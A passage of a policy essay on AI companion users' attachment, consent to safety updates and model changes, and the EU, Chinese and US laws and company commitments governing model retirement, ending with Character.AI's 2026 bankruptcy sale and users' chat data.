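This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Only 72 posts explicitly mentioned losing a choice, and the whole difference came from 31 that used words like "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also talked about rights. The other 41 were no more likely to talk about rights than posts that didn't explicitly mention choice. Very angry people may simply use words like "forced" and also talk about rights. The full set of posts came from just 381 accounts. On the other hand, Lai's software searched for set phrases and missed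 many complaints worded differently, so more posts probably objected to the loss of choice than it counted.

Wu's much larger collection shows what the protesters wanted OpenAI to do. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 27,560 made at least one specific demand. A post could make several demands, and the table leaves out those about stigma and rights in general.

| Demand | Share of posts with any demand |
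|---|---|
| Explain decisions, respond to users and take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Give users more control, including the right to refuse a switch | 20% |
| Provide fair notice, time to move and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Preserve old versions or let people run them independently | 4% |
| Compensate users or provide other redress | 1% |

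The right to refuse a switch comes closest to consent, and only a fifth of these posts asked for that or for other kinds of control. More than half didn't ask for GPT-4o back. Many of the protesters wanted explanations and answers, which a company can give while still making the change. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and Wu had not yet tested how reliably it classified demands. The 6,270 accounts also posted almost ten times each on average, so a few persistent people may have written a large share of the posts.

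Attachment may be more visible in some countries than in others. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first two days after GPT-4o's removal. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, which contained more insults, jokes and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the difference to a greater emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture. This may be right, but over 90% of the posts came from X, whose users may differ between countries in other ways.

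Naito concludes that attachment makes people less willing to accept mandatory updates, so companies and regulators have only a limited time to act before changes become too difficult. The posts don't test this, because Naito didn't ask anyone about regulation or compare how attached and unattached users felt about a change meant to protect them. OpenAI had also presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model, so the reaction is a poor guide to how people would respond to a change made for safety. Still, a provider would probably find it easier to agree on rules for changes before its users become attached.

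### A change in the middle of a conversation

In September 2025, ChatGPT began overriding users' choice of model by routing emotional conversations to a different one. According to Wu, OpenAI announced the routing on September 2, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on September 27 that the switch could happen partway through a chat. OpenAI had therefore given notice, but many users probably never read the announcement.

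Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could write about their father's death and get the next reply from a different model. The switch overrode a choice that users had to pay for, when they might mind most.

Asking a user for consent during a crisis would be a bad idea. If someone writes that they are about to kill themselves, a box asking them to approve a change of model would interrupt the conversation and give them a decision they may be in no state to make. For a similar reason, doctors treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without asking for consent.

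Most emotional conversations are not emergencies. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 10,000 involve a real crisis, and that the software detects 90 of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would then switch 585 conversations, of which 495, or about 85%, involved no crisis. Switching could still be worthwhile, because someone can die if the software misses a crisis, while an unwanted switch is usually just upsetting. But the provider should design the switch for people who don't need it as well as for those who do.

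A provider could ask for consent when an adult first picks a model. It could explain that some messages may trigger a switch to another model, and let the user choose that model from several that handle crises well. The app could label the switch when it happens and return to the original model afterwards. Ruth, whose messages about her husband might trigger the switch every few evenings, could ask someone to review her case.

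### Between consent and decree

A provider should at least tell users about a safety update beforehand and explain the reasons for it. This gives Ruth no control over the update, but it lets her prepare and lets outsiders question the decision. If the provider explains that its assistant praised thousands of people for skipping their medicines, a journalist or regulator can ask for the evidence. The provider may have to withhold some details, since a full description of a filter helps people evade it.

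Ruth gets more control if she can choose among safe options. She could pick a warm manner or a brisk one, as long as neither encouraged her to skip her tablets. But the company decides what counts as safe, and could leave her only one option.

Users who dislike the remaining options can take their data and leave, if they have another service to go to. Lai found relatively few accounts of people moving to one. One user felt that a companion called Rui would not be Rui without GPT-4o, and being able to export data does little to help someone who believes this.

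Consultation gives users some influence before the provider decides. For example, the patient panel for the benzodiazepine guideline objected to tapering without consent, and the clinicians kept the option but urged doctors to discuss the patient's reasons for disagreeing. A provider could recruit a similar panel at random from people who use the system in different ways, because the users who post most are unlikely to be typical. Wu wants users to have a clear role in the procedure before major changes, not only after a controversy.

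An appeal corrects a mistake about an individual user. If the software mistakes an adult for a fourteen-year-old, the adult should be able to show that it is wrong. Appeals require staff who can change the outcome, which is expensive, so a provider might reserve them for restrictions that take away something important.

Users could also agree in advance to a procedure for changes. Bedford, Kisaalita and colleagues (2022) explored a medical version of this in *Attitudes Toward a Pre-authorized Concealed Opioid Taper*. They described an imaginary trial to 74 patients who were taking or had taken high doses of opioids, and to 49 clinicians. Patients in the trial would agree to a three-month taper without knowing how much their dose fell each week, because the number of pills would stay the same. The idea came partly from an experiment in which people reported more pain when they knew doctors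 were stopping their morphine, but not when the doctors concealed it.

Nearly half of the patients were willing to join such a trial, and almost 80% of the clinicians were willing to refer someone. Others worried that not knowing would cause anxiety. One patient thought a planned, fully explained taper was far better than the sudden cuts others were facing. These were reactions to a story, and fewer than half of the patients explained their answers, but the responses suggest that some people will accept a change they can't predict if they have agreed to the process.

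The agreement for an AI companion could disclose everything. Ruth could agree that the provider will correct dangerous advice at once, announce other major changes eight weeks ahead and consult a panel of users about them. She would accept these rules instead of approving each update, as members of a club accept that a vote may go against them. Unlike ordinary terms of service, these rules would also bind the provider.

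It is hard to choose when to ask for consent. New users can decide without the pressure of attachment, but they don't yet know what they might lose. After a year with a companion they know this well, but may find it harder to refuse. A provider could ask users to accept its rules for safety updates at sign-up, and then again once a year when it has no change planned. Anyone who no longer accepted the rules could then leave without hurry and take their data.

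Some actions do require consent, because they do something new to users instead of declining to supply something. Examples include using private conversations to list the most dependent users and experimenting on people's attachment. A provider that tries an update on a small group to catch faults is taking an ordinary precaution. But if it makes an AI companion act coldly to measure how much people grieve, it is doing research on them and needs their consent, as any other researcher would.

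| Change | Is consent necessary? | What say should users have? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting advice that could kill someone | No | An explanation the same day and a way to report new faults |
| Switching models during a crisis | Not at that moment | An explanation beforehand, a visible label, a choice among safe models and an appeal |
| Making a companion less flattering | No | Notice, reasons, consultation and a choice of manner |
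| Ending a risky feature for children | No | An explanation for the child and the parents, and an appeal for adults mistaken for children |
| Removing romantic role-play for adults in no evident danger | No, but the provider needs a good reason not to leave the choice to them | The option to keep it where possible, otherwise notice and exit with their data |
| Profiling users' dependence or experimenting on their attachment | Yes | A separate request that they can refuse without losing the service |

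Romantic role-play is the hardest case in the table, because the risk falls mainly on adults who have chosen it. A company may still decide not to sell it, as a shop may with cigarettes. But if the company calls the removal a safety update, it should be able to say who it is protecting and from what. If the real reason is its reputation or the cost of checking ages, it should say so.

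## What do laws and companies' own commitments require?

Users have no general right to refuse a safety update, but some have legal rights when a provider makes one. EU law lets consumers end a contract if a change makes a service noticeably worse, and Chinese law requires providers to give notice when they end an AI companion service. These laws do much more to make providers inform users than to make providers help them.

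### A right to leave in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers contracts between businesses and consumers for digital services. Article 19 lets a provider change a service during a contract, beyond what is necessary to keep it in proper order, on four conditions:

1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
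3. The provider explains it clearly.
4. If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's access or use, the provider also tells them reasonably in advance what will change and when, and that they may end the contract. It must do this in a form they can keep, such as an email.

A consumer in the fourth situation has 30 days to leave free of charge, counted from the notice or the change, whichever comes later.

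Suppose Omar, who uses a companion called Wren, lives in Lisbon and paid €120 on January 1 for a year. On March 1 the company emails him to say that Wren will get a new, brisker personality on April 1. Omar can try the new Wren throughout April before deciding whether to keep it. If he leaves at the end of April, he should get back about €80 under the Directive's refund rules for the eight months he paid for and won't use.

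The company would also need a better contract than many providers have. A clause that lets it change anything at any time gives no reason for a change, so the clause would probably fail the first condition.

It is less certain that a court would see a new personality as more than minor harm. One of the Directive's recitals, which guide how courts read it, calls for this to be assessed objectively, based on the nature and purpose of the service. The purpose of a companion app is the relationship, so replacing the character looks serious. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening as they would to a friend has a weaker case, because it still answers questions and drafts emails after the change. The law may therefore protect Omar better than an equally attached user of a general assistant.

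Even if Omar wins this argument, he gets a refund but loses Wren. An exception in the same article is more useful to him, because it says the provider doesn't have to let consumers end the contract if they can keep the unchanged version in working order at no additional cost. This gives companies a reason to keep old versions available. But when OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, it did so only for paying customers. That would not have met the condition for people on free accounts, who would have had to start paying.

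### Safety updates under the same law

Article 19 applies only to changes that go beyond keeping a service "in conformity", which roughly means that it matches the contract and does what people can reasonably expect of it. A provider could argue that an assistant that praises people for skipping their medication is faulty, and that correcting it is a repair to which Article 19 does not apply.

That is a good result for advice about medicines, but a provider could apply the argument too broadly. In the update to the assistant used by Ruth, the invented widow, the better advice looks like a repair and the new coldness like a modification. Article 19 has no rule for a mixed change. Lawyers can also dispute what counts as a modification, which is one of the questions that *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021) addresses. For example, it is unclear whether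 sending a single emotional message to another model would count.

Article 19 has no explicit exception for emergencies either. If a safety update harms people's use of the service in more than a minor way, the provider still has to warn them "reasonably in advance". A court would probably accept a few hours' notice when lives were at risk, but the provider has to rely on the word "reasonably". The provider also can't use the exception for letting people keep the old version, because a dangerous version would not be in working order. The law therefore offers less to people affected by a safety update than to people affected by a redesign.

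National governments have little room to fill these gaps. According to the recitals, the European Union wanted to fully harmonise the rules on modification, which means that member states can't set stricter ones. A country that wanted companies to pay for counselling after changing a companion would probably need a different kind of law. Article 19 covers changes to a service that continues, so whether a company may close its app depends mostly on the contract and on national law.

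### China's rules on dependence and endings

China regulates AI companions much more directly. Its Interim Measures, which took effect on July 15, 2026, apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service and study tools that involve no such interaction, so they don't protect someone who depends on a chatbot only for office work. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the Measures article by article, and シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates them in full into Japanese.

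Several articles concern dependence. Providers must not flatter users so much that the users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer, and must not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. They must prominently remind users who show signs of excessive dependence that an AI is writing the replies, and must remind all users about time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation to keep them there. That rule would forbid the "one more thing" farewells found on several companion apps.

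The rules require much less of a provider that ends its service. Under Article 20, the provider must tell users beforehand or, if it can't, publish a notice promptly. The article sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require a refund, a referral or a farewell. Article 16 is more helpful because it requires providers to let users copy as well as delete their chat records.

The draft that China's internet regulator published for comment in December 2025 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) also required providers to handle the removal of individual functions properly, for example by giving advance notice. The final version mentions only stopping the service. Doubao's characters were probably a separate service under these rules, even though the Doubao app continued. But a provider that kept a companion running and retrained it to be cold would not have stopped a service, so Article 20 would not require it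 to warn users.

The draft also required a person to take over the conversation if a user said they were going to kill themselves. The final rules require the provider to intervene with suitable help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, but do not specify that a person must take over. The final version may be more realistic for a service with millions of users, but it weakens one of the few duties that would have put a distressed user in touch with a person.

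Article 24 requires providers to act on serious dangers, for instance by restricting functions or suspending the service, and to keep records. The rules therefore require quick action against a hazard but do not require providers to consider how that action will affect people who depend on the system.

This combination helps explain the abrupt closures in July. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, that companies withdrew their companion features mainly because complying would be expensive and the risks were uncertain. Nobody knows exactly how much feeling makes an interaction "emotional", so companies preferred to stop. The fines can't have been the main worry, since the highest is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a company to stop a service.

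The companies did tell their users. According to 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Doubao notified users at least a week before the closure and attributed it to an adjustment to the product's functions. The Decoder reports that Qwen's human-like characters were due to be removed on July 10, five days before its other custom agents. Such notices could satisfy Article 20 and still leave users with the sense of loss that Sixth Tone described. A regulator that bans companies from encouraging dependence should expect some of them to cut off people who are already dependent, and should plan for those people in the same rules.

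### American laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. They must make clear that they aren't human if a reasonable person could be misled. If the provider knows that users are minors, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and have measures against sexually explicit material. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion is not human.

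Both laws regulate how a companion behaves while it is running. Neither requires a provider to warn users before changing or withdrawing a companion, to let them export their conversations, or to check on them afterwards. The laws' requirements would stop applying to a companion once the company shut it down, even if it did so overnight.

Some newer American measures address particular manipulative tactics, such as reward loops and messages in which a chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the US still has no statute for adults resembling China's general ban on inducing dependence. It considers the Chinese approach reasonable in principle but hard to apply because so much of it is ambiguous.

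*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) attributes the difference to political philosophy. In this account, American law treats the relationship as the user's own choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their wider social life. The paper discusses the draft Chinese rules, but the final rules have the same general aim. Neither approach leads naturally to a duty to end the relationship well, because its ending is a private misfortune under the American approach and looks like a success under the Chinese one, which treats the relationship as a danger.

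### What companies promise

OpenAI has gradually given more warning, but the amount still varies from model to model. Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" without saying how much, so it is hard to say whether the 15 days that GPT-4o's users got in 2026 broke that promise. OpenAI offers some enterprise and university customers extra time with older models, but it offers no equivalent to individuals whose work relies on one.

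In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model and the possibility that models themselves have interests. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expresses.

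A company can preserve a model without letting people use it. If Anthropic keeps an old Claude model's weights in storage, users who miss the model can't talk to it, but the company could bring it back later. That possibility makes the loss less final, which may comfort some people and leave others waiting for the model's return. Anthropic kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying subscribers. Developers who build on Anthropic's models get at least 60 days' notice of a retirement.

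Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, also covers reliance, and treats it as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection, such as when they ask for a piece of code without wanting to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. This could make a later change less harmful, because a user who also has friends to turn to would lose less support. But the constitution guides Claude's conduct during the relationship, and doesn't commit Anthropic to anything when the relationship ends.

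Luka came closer to what attached users want when it gave existing Replika users their earlier companions back. But it did so in response to their distress, so someone who subscribes today can't treat it as a promise about the next update.

### Informing users and supporting them

The table compares what these laws and policies offer when a provider changes or withdraws a system.

| Source | Before | During | Afterwards |
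|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 19 | Clear information, in advance if the harm is more than minor | No extra cost | 30 days to leave, with a refund for unused time |
| China's Interim Measures | Notice that a service will end, where possible | A copy of chat records; help for users in danger while the service runs | No specific duty |
| California and New York | No duty | A suicide protocol while the companion runs | No duty |
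| OpenAI | Notice of varying length | Old version for some business and education customers | Old conversations continue on a new model |
| Anthropic | 60 days for developers | A trial support page about moving between models | Preserved weights, usually without access |

Most of the entries that help an attached user are in the first column. This is understandable, because a regulator can easily check whether a company sent an email on March 1 but would struggle to decide whether it had comforted people adequately in May. Even a small company can also afford to give notice.

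But some kinds of support are just as easy to check, such as a working export tool, a refund within 14 days, or a staffed helpline for a month after a companion closes. A law could require these, and China's rule on copying chat records shows that a legislature can write such a duty in a sentence. Requiring practical help would be worthwhile, since loneliness on Reddit rose more after changes that came without it. The law could also require companies to set aside money for a helpline in advance.

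### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's bankruptcy tested what protects users when a provider is failing. The company filed on October 12, 2026, and wanted to sell or license substantially all its assets, according to its court notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets included people's conversations. State attorneys general put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026).

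US bankruptcy law can require an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court if a sale would break the bankrupt company's privacy policy. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for one. The company replied that its policy already permitted the transfer, and on October 30 the judge encouraged it to consider an ombudsman but didn't insist.

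Character.AI's policy has a clause allowing the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets, according to ConductAtlas, which records the terms of online services. But the attorneys general told the court that the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Teenage users would be much more likely to remember that promise than the clause.

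The states also proposed nine conditions on how a buyer could use the data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page draft contract. The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it. The judge made Character.AI reveal that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the company. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explained that the bidder's $10 million offer depended on a court order to move users' chats without asking them again, and that its privacy promises would end when the sale closed. By late November, Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, counted 41 states and Washington, D.C. among the opponents.

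Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid worth over $32 million, $24.7 million of it in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.ai said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would keep the platform running and that existing users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It denied that it was selling to a data buyer. The court still has to approve the deal at a hearing set for December 7 and 8, and Character.ai expects to complete it around December 31.

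For an adult attached to a character, this is a much better result than Soulmate's users or Moxie's owners got. If the sale goes through, the character should still be there in January, with the record of their conversations. Moxie's new owner received no such record. Selling a service with its data preserves much of the relationship that deletion would destroy, but it leaves people's secrets less protected.

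The company could leave that choice to each user by emailing everyone before the sale closes and letting them move, download or delete their account. It is harder to decide what to do with people who don't reply, because some will have lost interest and others will have missed the email. China's Interim Measures are stricter, forbidding providers to give chat data to a third party without the user's clear consent unless another law allows it. Such a rule protects privacy well, but in a bankruptcy, attached users who miss the email could lose their companions.

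The sale will not transfer under-18s' accounts or any associated data to the new owner, which answers the attorneys general's most serious objection. Minors had presumably suffered most of the harm of losing a companion a year earlier, when the company ended open-ended chat for them. But some had kept using its characters for stories and videos, and the announcement doesn't mention an export tool or any other help for them. A 17-year-old who turns 18 in January could miss the cutoff by a few weeks and lose two years of stories.
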